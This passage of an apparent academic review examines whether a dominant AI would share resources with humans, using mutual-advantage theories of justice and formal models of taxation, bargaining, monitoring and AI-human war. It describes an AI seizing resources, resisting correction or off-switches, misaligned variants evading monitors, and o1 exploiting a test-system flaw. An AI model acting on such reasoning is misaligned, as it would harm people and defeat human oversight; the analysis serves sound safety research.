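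Even human sympathy may not protect the weak well. Zagorac argues that what Hume calls humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can feel for anyone whose suffering they notice, but they mostly act on behalf of those close to them. Experiments on how people share when nothing compels them give more detail, but they don't show that an AI would behave the same way.

Being treated gently is also much less than being entitled to a share. A kind farmer feeds and shelters his animals without thinking that half the farm belongs to them. If humans needed 15 of the 100 units to live comfortably, an AI with humane feelings might let them have 15, or even 20. Humans who wanted 50 could ask for more kindness, but on Hume's account they couldn't complain that the AI was keeping something that belonged to them.

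### The vulnerability objection

Many philosophers think that a theory with these results can't be a theory of justice, because weak people need the protection of justice most. They call this the *vulnerability objection*, and usually raise it against theories that seem to exclude young children and people with severe, permanent disabilities.

In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) explains that people can be vulnerable in this sense even if they contribute something, because self-interested partners care whether someone adds more than they take out. If humans needed 8 units to stay alive and added only 3 to what the AI could produce alone, the AI would lose 5 units by including them. Eriksson adds that people can also be vulnerable because they pose no threat, in which case others gain nothing by agreeing not to harm them. Humans might be useless to an AI but able to sabotage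 it, or harmless but useful. They would be fully vulnerable if they were both useless and harmless.

Gauthier accepted that his theory left some people out. Sugden quotes him as saying that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier advised readers who found such conclusions shocking to trust the theory over their intuitions.

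Other defenders have tried to include the vulnerable. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that the objection depends on an extra assumption, the *Contribution Requirement*, that only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation may share in them. A theory of mutual advantage could instead exclude only those who are able to contribute and refuse. Vanderschraaf thinks that without the requirement the theory might extend too far, to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

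His later book, *Strategic Justice*, supports this with a game that members of a community play repeatedly. In each round, a provider produces some good and meets a recipient. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient can't do anything, so the provider could keep everything. Roles are random in each round, and anyone may be inactive at some point.

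Members can sustain a rule that providers always give half, even to inactive recipients. A member who offers an innocent partner less than half is treated as guilty from then on. Providers offer that member nothing, and active recipients reject whatever the member offers. A member who keeps the whole good once therefore loses more in later rounds than they gained by keeping it.

The rule works like insurance. Vanderschraaf considers a member who meets an inactive recipient every time she provides. According to Eriksson, this member still benefits from the rule if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

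A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the good consists of 100 units and utility is the square root of the units a member receives. By giving half away, the provider reduces her utility from 10 to 7.07, a loss of 2.93. When she is inactive, getting half raises her utility from 0 to 7.07. If she is inactive for a fraction *p* of the rounds and provides in the others, she gains from the rule when

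7.07 × p > 2.93 × (1 − p),

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.2929.

An AI with backup copies and spare power stations might almost never be helpless, and if it were, other AIs would probably be better able than humans to rescue it. Such an AI would contribute to the insurance without expecting to benefit from it.

Eriksson's main criticism applies even when members are often helpless. In the game, they have reason to prefer sharing with all inactive recipients to sharing with none, but they would do better still by excluding those who will always be inactive. Suppose ten AIs have 100 units between them, insure one another against breakdowns and spend 10 units on supporting humans. If they stopped supporting humans, each would have one more unit and the same insurance.

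Members can exclude the permanently vulnerable only if they can identify them. Eriksson thinks this is usually fairly easy with severe disability, and an AI would find it much easier to tell a human from another AI.

The threat of punishment doesn't solve the problem. As Eriksson points out, suitable punishments can make self-interested agents do almost anything, but this doesn't explain why they would set up punishments that force them to give resources away. Several AIs of similar strength could set up such an arrangement, but a single dominant AI would have no equals to punish it.

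Chad Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three objections that critics may be making. One is that no theory of mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game answers this objection, because a single example is enough to show that such protection is possible.

Critics may instead object that protection for the vulnerable depends on circumstances. If justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every relevant situation, it isn't enough that the vulnerable do well in some games. Van Schoelandt accepts that mutual advantage can't guarantee protection, and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice.

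The remaining objection is that mutual advantage probably won't protect the vulnerable. Van Schoelandt treats this as a reason to study which conditions make their inclusion more or less likely. This version of the objection matters most for humans and a dominant AI. In Vanderschraaf's game, the strong are more likely to include the weak if they expect to be weak themselves, can't easily tell who will never contribute, and have equals who will punish them for refusing. A single dominant AI could lack all of these reasons to include humans.

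Sugden accepts that a community could adopt Vanderschraaf's rule, but denies that the rule is mutually advantageous. He compares it with a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers collected money for sick or injured colleagues. In his model, workers stay in good standing by contributing whenever the rules require it, and only those in good standing get help. Each worker contributes because he may need the money himself one day.

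Suppose the workers also treat people who can never contribute as being in good standing. If there are few enough of these people, everyone else still has a reason to follow the rule. But two people would never have started such a practice if only one of them could help the other. Sugden therefore regards the extension as a duty of humanity. It could come about if the workers slightly extended a familiar rule, from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Once the wider rule existed, people would follow it out of self-interest and come to see it as an obligation. Sugden doesn't see why it would matter whether anyone called it justice.

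The reason for the help might not matter to a disabled worker, since the help would be the same. It would matter more to humans who depended on an AI, because Sugden's explanation relies on habits of human psychology. The workers stretch the rule because they feel it would be inhumane to exclude someone over a disability that isn't their fault, but an AI could keep the narrower rule without discomfort.

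Other philosophers have tried to show that apparently vulnerable people do contribute. Eriksson finds that each of their suggestions leaves some people out. Society could install ramps or reorganise work so that more people can take part, but self-interested people would pay for this only if they got more back than it cost them. An AI would make the same calculation before redesigning a factory so that humans could work in it.

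Some writers suggest that the vulnerable contribute love and care. Eriksson replies that nobody's survival should depend on making a powerful person feel loved, and that the arrangement would invite abuse. People whose survival depended on an AI's affection would face the same danger.

Another proposal is to count obeying the law as a contribution, because even someone who can't work can refrain from crime. But selfish people would reward this restraint only in proportion to the damage it prevented, so humans who offered to refrain from sabotage would again be relying on their threat advantage. And if the AI offered only to leave them in peace in return, humans who couldn't produce what they need might still starve.

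Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf can include the permanently vulnerable only by adding a moral assumption. People who follow their own interests have no reason to drop the Contribution Requirement, so the theorist must be dropping it to avoid an unjust result. Vanderschraaf similarly objects that Gauthier's baseline already contains the property rights it is supposed to explain. In a Swedish-language article, Eriksson (2024) reviews a range of replies to the vulnerability objection and again finds that none solves the problem.

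Eriksson does see promise in using the theory to explain why people believe in sharing. Early human groups benefited from sharing in general, and keeping track of who could never repay them may not have been worth the effort. This could explain why humans feel that justice includes the vulnerable. The same explanation wouldn't predict that feeling in an AI that could keep such records with almost no effort.

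### Does a just principle have to move the strong?

The best defence of mutual advantage starts from the idea that morality is supposed to guide action, and it doesn't depend on protecting everyone. Suppose impartial reasoning establishes that humans should get 50 units, but the AI can get 90 by ignoring that conclusion, and nothing it cares about gives it a reason not to. The impartial principle may be correct, but it won't guide the AI, which is the only party whose conduct it was meant to change.

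Hume presents a related argument on behalf of those who think morality comes from feeling. If people lost all warmth towards virtue and all disgust at vice, morality would no longer tend to regulate their lives. Defenders of mutual advantage do not rely on such feelings. They assume little about motives, so a principle they can justify might guide even an agent that cares about nobody else. Such an AI could willingly follow a rule that gives humans 5 units and the AI 95.

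The defence also raises a problem for anyone who says that justice both benefits everyone and ignores bargaining power. Someone who insists on equal shares for humans and this AI has to give up the claim that justice always benefits everyone, at least if benefit is measured against what each side could get by seizure.

Impartialists reply that whether a claim is valid doesn't depend on whether anyone honors it. If a court orders a rich man to repay a loan and he flees abroad, the lender may never see the money, but the man still owes it, and he would owe just as much if he were better at hiding. Rippon, Zala and colleagues state the principle behind this reply, that no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from facts alone. The AI's power to seize 90 units could therefore justify its share only when combined with a moral premise, such as that nobody has a duty to accept a loss.

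Defenders of justice as mutual advantage think a requirement binds an agent only if the agent has a reason to follow it. This is a respectable view about reasons, but it is as open to dispute as the view that strength doesn't justify a larger share. It also has the awkward consequence that the less an agent cares about others, the fewer duties it has towards them. A developer could then release an AI from its duties to humans by training it not to care about humans.

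A principle can also guide parties other than the strongest one. If the AI's developers believed that humans were entitled to an equal share, they could try to give it the goal of respecting that share. Courts, voters and rival AIs could use the same principle when deciding whom to support. Impartial justice would have no effect only if nobody with influence cared about it.

Applying an impartialist principle directly might still be unwise, since humans who held out for 50 units could end up with nothing. Van Schoelandt mentions Cohen's distinction between fundamental principles of justice and *rules of regulation*, which people adopt for their effects in particular circumstances. With this distinction, an impartialist can say that humans are entitled to 50 units and also advise them to accept 5, because accepting would be prudent even though the terms would still be unjust.

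### What each side has to concede

Defenders of mutual advantage have to concede that, on their theory, humans could lose every claim of justice merely by becoming weak and useless. They can add duties of humanity, as Hume did, but these offer little security against an AI without humane feelings. They could also add a rule that includes the vulnerable however much others lose by it, but if Eriksson is right, they would then be relying on the kind of moral premise they wanted to avoid. They still have a good account of which terms self-interested parties might uphold. To call those terms just, they need a further argument, and the ransom example suggests that the parties' consent won't provide it.

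Impartialists have to concede that even if they are right, humans may not get any more resources. Their argument shows that the AI's strength is a bad reason for giving it more, but it gives an AI that is indifferent to justice no reason to care about that.

Theories that reject threat advantage also have to say whose interests an impartial judge should consider. Rawls described society as a fair system of cooperation, and Sugden notes that he set aside people whose disabilities permanently prevent them from cooperating. Humans with nothing to offer an AI might fall outside such a theory even though it rejects threat advantage. Some of Rawls's followers have tried to extend his theory. According to Van Schoelandt, Cynthia Stark would include people with severe disabilities at a later stage, when the parties design a constitution.

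A broader theory could give standing to anyone who can reason or suffer, regardless of what they contribute. Humans would then keep their standing even if they stopped being useful, and any AI that met the test would have standing too. A test based on suffering would also include many of the animals Hume had in mind, which humans have mostly treated as having no claims of justice.

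## How much would a dominant AI leave to humans out of self-interest?

An AI that cared nothing about justice might still leave humans some resources if it gained by doing so. Two writers have built formal models of when this would happen. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a powerful AI with no concern for humans would usually not take everything they have. Mohseni argues that if such an AI wanted what humans had and no longer needed or feared them, it would leave them worse off than they were before AI. The models differ mainly in the assumed value of human work to the AI.

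### Punishing the AI or fleeing to a rival

Thompson's AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc to do it. Humans own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal. Stealing is more profitable if nobody punishes it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position in stages.

At first, humans can punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather buy zinc than be punished, but the threat works only if humans would carry it out. Suppose humans lose 40 units from a theft. If they would lose only 25 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it, and an AI that expects this will trade. If they would lose 60, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

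A dominant AI could evade or reverse any punishment, so Thompson next considers several equally strong AIs that each control a territory. None of them can rob humans in another's territory. If the local AI takes everything, humans permanently move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can prevent this by *skimming*, which means taking so little that moving isn't worthwhile. A patient AI will skim, because it would lose years of income after one large theft.

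This protection fails if the AIs collude, as Thompson acknowledges. It also covers only what people can take with them. Engineers and some machines could move to another AI's territory, but farmland and mines would stay behind.

### Taxing instead of seizing

If there is only one dominant AI, humans have nowhere to flee. In that case, Thompson relies on an idea from Mancur Olson, an economist who studied predatory governments. Olson argued that a ruler with a secure monopoly has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce, because it can take more when they produce more.

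If the AI seizes everything, it gets *S* that year. Humans then have little reason to produce much, so it gets only *s* in every later year. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year. The AI's *discount factor*, δ, is the value it places today on one unit received a year from now, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T ÷ (1 − δ). Seizing is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good for the AI when

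T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

Suppose seizure brings the AI 100 units in the first year and 5 in each later year, while a tax brings 30 a year. The AI will tax if its discount factor is at least 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. Taxing is worth 300 and seizing 145 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.5 taxing is worth 60 and seizing 105.

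A lender with a discount factor of 0.74 would want interest of about 36% a year, so the AI doesn't have to be very patient by human standards. Thompson expects it to be much more patient than people, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. But its patience also depends on what it could do with the resources in the meantime. If it could double its holdings every year, a unit today would be worth two units next year. Its effective discount factor would then be 0.5 even if it expected to exist forever, and it would seize everything while its growth stayed that fast.

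The AI never trades in this model, because a tax brings it zinc without payment. It also sets the tax to suit itself. Suppose humans would produce 100 units a year if nobody taxed them, and that they produce less as the tax rises:

| Tax rate | Human output | AI's revenue | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The AI chooses the 50% rate. Humans survive and keep producing, but they have 30 units instead of 100 and get nothing in return for the tax. The model is therefore a reason to think an AI might keep humans alive, but not a reason to expect a fair division.

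Thompson suggests that the AI might do better by limiting its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule. People are more willing to open a mine if they know that nobody will confiscate it. The AI would accept such a limit only if the extra output was worth more to it than the freedom it gave up. The limit would also have to keep binding the AI as it grew stronger.

The same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves humans. Thompson argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these increased output, and would have no reason for pointless cruelty. But the AI could still have reason to be cruel when it benefited from it, and would have no reason to feed people who can't work. These are people whom theories of mutual advantage have trouble including, and they would again have no protection.

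### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has no long-term interest in humans. It gets a single chance to take from them, perhaps because many AIs have an uncertain claim to the same zinc. If humans had already mined a large amount, they would lose it all. But humans move first, and they can produce only what they need to survive. Since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, it has to pay in advance if it wants a large supply.

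Suppose the AI would gain 40 from trade and 30 from ignoring humans and doing something else. The zinc arrives only after a delay, so the AI will pay in advance if its discount factor for that delay is at least 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who then live at subsistence level. Thompson adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

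Humans do better in the credit model, where the AI pays them in advance, than in the taxing model, even though Thompson presents the credit model as the bleakest case. The result depends on a change in the AI's payoffs: in the taxing model the AI gains more from robbing even discouraged humans than from trading with them, while in the credit model it gains more from trade than from robbing people who produce very little. If the taxing model's ranking held in the credit model, the AI would take what little humans produced and pay nothing.

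It is also unclear why humans would deliver the zinc. Thompson assumes that if they didn't, the AI would take what little they had. But in the same model the AI gains more by ignoring poor humans than by robbing them, so it might not bother. Humans could then keep the advance and mine nothing. An AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay unless it could easily take its payment back.

### Would human work stay worth taxing?

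An AI gains from taxing humans only if it gets more from their output than it could get by using their land and energy itself. Thompson argues in a footnote that human output would stay valuable because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that each producer should specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output. An AI might be better than humans at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them, to free its computing power for designing nanomachines.

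In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith illustrates the principle with a doctor. A certain amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at other work, which is less than $200. The doctor therefore keeps the job, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

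This works because computing power is scarce and humans don't need any. Smith accepts that the argument can fail when AI and humans compete for something they both need. If more energy could always be turned into more AI, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks chips may remain the bottleneck, since the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, he still recommends legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use. Humans facing a dominant AI might not have a government that could enforce those limits.

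Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the principle of comparative advantage itself in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The usual calculation assumes that both producers go on existing whatever happens. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. *On comparative advantage and AGI* applies the point to wages. People still keep some horses for entertainment, but the principle doesn't guarantee that everyone who wants a job will find one, or that it will pay enough to live on.

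Suppose a worker produces goods worth 6 units, and the AI could make goods worth 10 with the energy that supports the worker. If the worker has to keep the energy, both sides can gain from trade, but the AI would gain more by taking it.

If the AI could run the mines and farms itself, seizing them wouldn't ruin its future income. In Thompson's taxing condition, this raises *s*, the yearly income the AI gets after a seizure. The table keeps the example's other numbers: 100 units from seizure in the first year and 30 a year from taxes.

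| AI's yearly income after seizure | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 40 | None |

Once the AI could make more than 30 units a year without humans, no amount of patience on its part would protect them. A more patient AI would have more reason to seize everything, because it would give more weight to the extra income in later years. Payment in advance would also fail, because humans couldn't deter the AI by threatening to stop making something it didn't need. Thompson's claim that the worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience to fail together is true only while human output remains worth taxing.

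### When exchange leaves humans better off than before AI

Mohseni's model covers both an AI that needs humans and one that doesn't. The test is whether humans end up better off than they were before AI, which is a version of the no-interaction baseline. The answer depends on four features of the relationship:

- *Independence* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human cooperation.
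- *The cost humans can impose* is the output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed and humans fought back, as a fraction of its full output.
- *Bargaining power* is the AI's weight in the asymmetric Nash solution.
- *Alignment* is the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 for no concern to 1 for concern about nothing else.

Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so humans need only 10 of the 100 units to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose also that the AI has no concern for humans and that its independence is 80%, meaning that with all 100 units and no human help, it produces as much as it would with 80 units and human help. The AI then gains from cooperation as long as humans get fewer than 20 units. Since humans need only 10, any share between 10 and 20 units leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

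If the AI's independence rises to 95%, it will give up at most 5 units, and no such agreement exists. Exchange can keep humans above their pre-AI level only while independence is below one minus the share they need, which is 90% here. (If the AI has to give humans a larger share than this to keep their labour and institutions going, that larger share sets the limit.)

This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes 100 times as capable produces 100 times as much both with and without human help, so the fraction it would give up for that help stays the same. A very capable AI may have to treat humans well if it can't make its own chips, while a less capable one with robot-run factories may not. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still depends on humans, as well as how capable the systems are.

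Humans' ability to damage the AI gives them leverage in the same way as its dependence on them. If the AI is 95% independent but would lose another 10% of its full output in a conflict, it will give up to 15% of that output to avoid one. This kind of leverage does shrink as the AI becomes more capable. Sabotage that destroys 50 units of output is a 10% loss for an AI that produces 500, but only a 1% loss for one that produces 5,000. The relationship also stops being mutually beneficial if humans can offer only restraint, because the AI would do better if they didn't exist.

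Humans may not get a good agreement even when one is possible. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get only their disagreement payoff or the minimum that keeps them working, whichever is better for them. If humans need 10 units but 5 are enough to keep them working, and their disagreement payoff is no better, they get 5, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. This leaves them in much the same position as the people Thompson's AI taxes.

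Mohseni tested the model on 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62.3% of them, an AI with no concern for humans could have reached an agreement that kept humans above their pre-AI level. It reached such an agreement in only 36.8%, and the difference comes from its bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

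Competition among AIs for human partners can raise the human share, but only up to what human cooperation is worth. AIs that are 80% independent will bid up to 20 units, while fully independent AIs will bid nothing, however many of them there are.

A possible objection is that very unequal partnerships in nature can last. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that began living inside larger cells, and they still live there. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Farm animals survive because people breed them, but people who hope for a partnership with AI don't want that kind of arrangement.

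Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent of humans as it becomes more capable, but the model can't show this. The assumption would hold if AI could do every human job and robots could run the whole chip supply chain. But if people keep finding new work that AI needs them to do, AI might always depend on them.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

If the AI becomes fully independent and humans can't harm it, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them. Let *k* be the AI's capability, the output towards its own goal that it could get from all the resources. Let *x* be the share of the resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI, and let *b* be their payoff at that level.

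Leaving humans this share costs the AI kx of its own output. If its alignment is α, it values that loss at (1 − α)kx and the benefit to humans at αb. The benefit outweighs the loss only if

α > kx ÷ (kx + b).

In the example, *x* is 0.1. On Mohseni's scale, where unlimited resources would give humans a payoff of 1, *b* is 0.632. The table shows this lower bound, which applies under any bargaining rule, and the level required when the AI has all the bargaining power.

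| AI's capability, k | Lower bound on alignment | Alignment required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The last column is higher because the first few units help humans most. An AI that could set the terms alone would stop giving once the next unit was worth more to its own goal than to humans. It might therefore give only 5 units even if it would rather give 10 than nothing.

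Like the egalitarian solution, these numbers depend on the units of the two payoffs. Doubling every number on the human scale would lower the bound at a capability of 10 from 0.61 to 0.44. An alignment of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that an AI behaves well 99% of the time.

The trend towards 1 doesn't depend on the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI grows more capable, another unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it compared with what that unit is worth to humans at their pre-AI level. An AI that wants endless computing power might fit the premise, while one that wants to prove a single theorem probably wouldn't.

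The alignment required depends heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. Mohseni looked at cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans would lose heavily in a conflict. The median alignment required was 0.984 if the value grew and 0.511 if it didn't. The choice of bargaining solution mattered much less. When the AI was more than 80% independent and its goals were insatiable, the median was between 0.96 and 0.98 under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

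Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect AIs to have demanding goals. A company that built an easygoing AI would earn less than it could, so it or a competitor would then build one that tried harder. He also points to a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to retrieve hidden text by breaking into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, restarted the program and had it print the text. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but not a desire for unlimited resources. The commercial argument is stronger, but companies might also profit from an AI that works hard on each task and then stops.

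Alignment also protects humans less if the AI cares about the wrong measure of their welfare. Suppose an AI has an alignment of 0.95 but cares about a measure that rises only half as much as the human payoff. Under Mohseni's formula, it would bargain like an AI with an alignment of 0.90 that cared about the human payoff itself.

### Which humans keep their leverage?

Identical suppliers undercut one another, so humans keep leverage only at a *chokepoint*, where someone controls an input that the AI can't get elsewhere. Some proposals would govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. That control gives leverage to the people who hold the chips, rather than to humans in general.

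In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing power. This elite stays above its pre-AI level without any alignment until the AI is 92% independent. To do the same, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is 50% independent and 0.96 when it is 90% independent. Average human welfare could therefore look reassuring while most people were worse off.

The gap comes from the further assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose far more in a conflict. When Mohseni gives them the elite's bargaining power and conflict losses, they need no alignment at 50% independence. Both assumptions are plausible for people whom the AI can easily replace, but they mean that the elite is not protected only by controlling a scarce input. The rest could also do well if the elite shared its gains, but they would then depend on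 its goodwill.

### Which AIs would spread?

Suppose aligned variants of an AI leave humans 10% of their resources, misaligned variants leave nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Unless the misaligned variants are penalized, they will gradually take over.

Large enough penalties can prevent this. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take half of their resources, the average loss is 15%. This is more than the 10% the aligned variants give away, so the misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss is 7.5%, and the misaligned variants spread. Mohseni counts any loss as a penalty, including when developers retire a variant or customers abandon it. People could therefore keep a population aligned by choosing which AIs to run, as long as they could tell the variants apart.

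If AIs monitor one another, there is a tipping point. Suppose monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants when all the other AIs are aligned, but misaligned AIs don't report one another. Once a third of the population is misaligned, monitors catch only 20%, and the average loss falls to 10%. Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

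A single generous AI wouldn't solve the problem. If several AIs care about humans, each would prefer that another AI provide for them. The AIs that give up resources also grow more slowly than those that don't. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources cares less about humans than a fully independent AI would have to, the human share eventually falls to the pre-AI level or below. The proof assumes that what an AI keeps determines how fast it grows. If humans still decided which AIs got more computing power, generosity might help an AI to spread.

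### Could humans become too cheap to be worth harming?

An AI might make the economy so large that supporting humans would take almost none of its resources, but this alone would give it no reason to support them. In an extreme case, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than one billionth of the Sun's light. MIRI's essay compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. He could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

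Mohseni gives the same reply. An independent AI that doesn't care about humans loses something, however little, on every unit it leaves them. But he accepts that growth helps if the AI cares a little. If resources in human hands become more productive as fast as the AI becomes more capable, humans need a smaller and smaller share. The alignment required in the example then stays at 0.73 instead of rising towards 1, even if the AI has all the bargaining power.

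The small share of resources that humans need is therefore a good reason for optimism about an AI with moderate concern for them. Whether that share is small enough depends on how far human needs can shrink. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would power every human body. But people also need land, food and materials, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. In its early years, an AI would probably also want the mines and power stations on Earth, because they are the closest. Leaving these to humans could be a much greater sacrifice for the AI than leaving humans some sunlight later.

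### Would an independent AI leave humans alone?

Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites as an opponent, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. People who run governments and power stations can obstruct an AI's plans, but once they have lost that power, attacking them may not be worth the trouble.

Mohseni agrees that humans keep what they had before AI if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything of theirs. The partnership still ends, because neither side benefits from the other. Humans lose if the AI wants the same land, energy or materials and outbids them. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an AI whose goals are limited, or one that can pursue them somewhere else.

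Even an AI that wanted nothing from humans might harm them by accident, for example by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less, and that the greater the damage, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But an AI that wanted nothing from humans would have no use for their payment.

Humans might want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably beside it. In a further version of Mohseni's model, humans value this control so much that no increase in consumption makes up for losing all of it. An AI with limited goals may be willing to provide food and energy but still resist correction, which could stop it from reaching its goals. If it has all the bargaining power, it will accept correction only if it cares enough about what humans want. The level of care required rises with the chance that humans will use their control to change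 what the AI does, but not with the AI's capability.

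## Can terms agreed early bind an AI that later grows stronger?

If humans lose leverage as AI becomes more independent, they could try to settle terms while they still have some, but the agreement may not bind an AI that later grows stronger. For example, an AI that depends on human chip factories might agree to leave humans 40 of every 100 units of resources permanently. If it could later seize 90 instead of keeping its agreed 60, it would gain by breaking the agreement, and humans who foresaw this would have little reason to rely on its promise.

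Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Mohseni takes the idea from James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006), who studied why states go to war. A state that is gaining strength can't convince others that it won't demand better terms later, which gives a declining rival a reason to act early. The problem can arise even if the AI is sincere today and both sides know exactly how strong it will become.

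### How a shift in power can lead to war

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to humans and AI. The model treats war as a lottery in which the winner takes whatever survives. If humans win with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, humans expect a share of p(1 − d) from fighting and the AI expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These shares add up to less than the whole, so some peaceful division is better for both. For example, if there are 100 units, each side is equally likely to win and war destroys 20 units, each side expects 40 from fighting. Both then prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

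This reasoning can fail when the odds change over time. Suppose the parties divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A war would destroy 20 units a year from then on, and the winner would take the other 80. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 5% chance next year.

If humans and the AI fight now, humans expect 64 units a year, or 128 over two years, and the AI expects 32 over the same period. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave humans 74 units each year and the AI 26. But next year the AI could expect 76 units from a war, so it wouldn't settle for 26 and would leave humans at most 24. Even if it gave them all 100 units this year, they would end up with 124, which is less than the 128 they expect from fighting now. Humans therefore attack now.

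A smaller shift in power needn't lead to war. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, the Nash solution would give each side 50 units next year. Humans would then accept peace for 78 units or more this year, which the AI could provide. Giving resources in advance can replace a promise as long as the AI has enough to give. Goldstein reports a similar argument by Fearon, that rational parties may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. Goldstein considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous shifts.

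Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain power quickly. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may speed up their own development. But the evidence for abrupt jumps comes from benchmark scores, and Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war.

That uncertainty could itself lead to war. If humans and the AI each believed they had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 64 units from war, and no division of 100 units could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because humans and AI have never fought a war from which to judge the odds. Each side might also bluff about its strength.

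Some agreements are hard to make because carrying them out would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage. Similarly, an AI that accepted an off-switch would have less power to resist later human demands. If humans instead let the AI improve itself, even within limits, it would gain more power to renegotiate those limits.

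Even if war began, both sides might want to limit it. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by recognising conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein notes that many of these boundaries have no equivalent for an AI. An AI may have no civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more symmetrical, for example by giving AIs their own territory.

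Goldstein's analysis covers AI with roughly human-level power, not an AI so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting humans. It is therefore most relevant to the period before an AI becomes dominant, when humans might still win.

### Halting development

Humans might be able to prevent a shift in power without starting a war. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, they can halt the development of more capable and independent AI, which preserves the first period's terms. If they let development continue, the parties negotiate again, with the AI in a stronger position.

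Suppose humans get 40 of 100 units in the first period. If development continues, the economy will grow to 1,000 units, but the AI will be able to limit humans to 10. Humans will therefore halt development, which leaves them with 40 units and the AI with 60. Both would do better if development continued and the AI left humans 100 of the 1,000 units. The AI would promise this to avoid the halt, but once it was stronger it would do better by leaving them 10.

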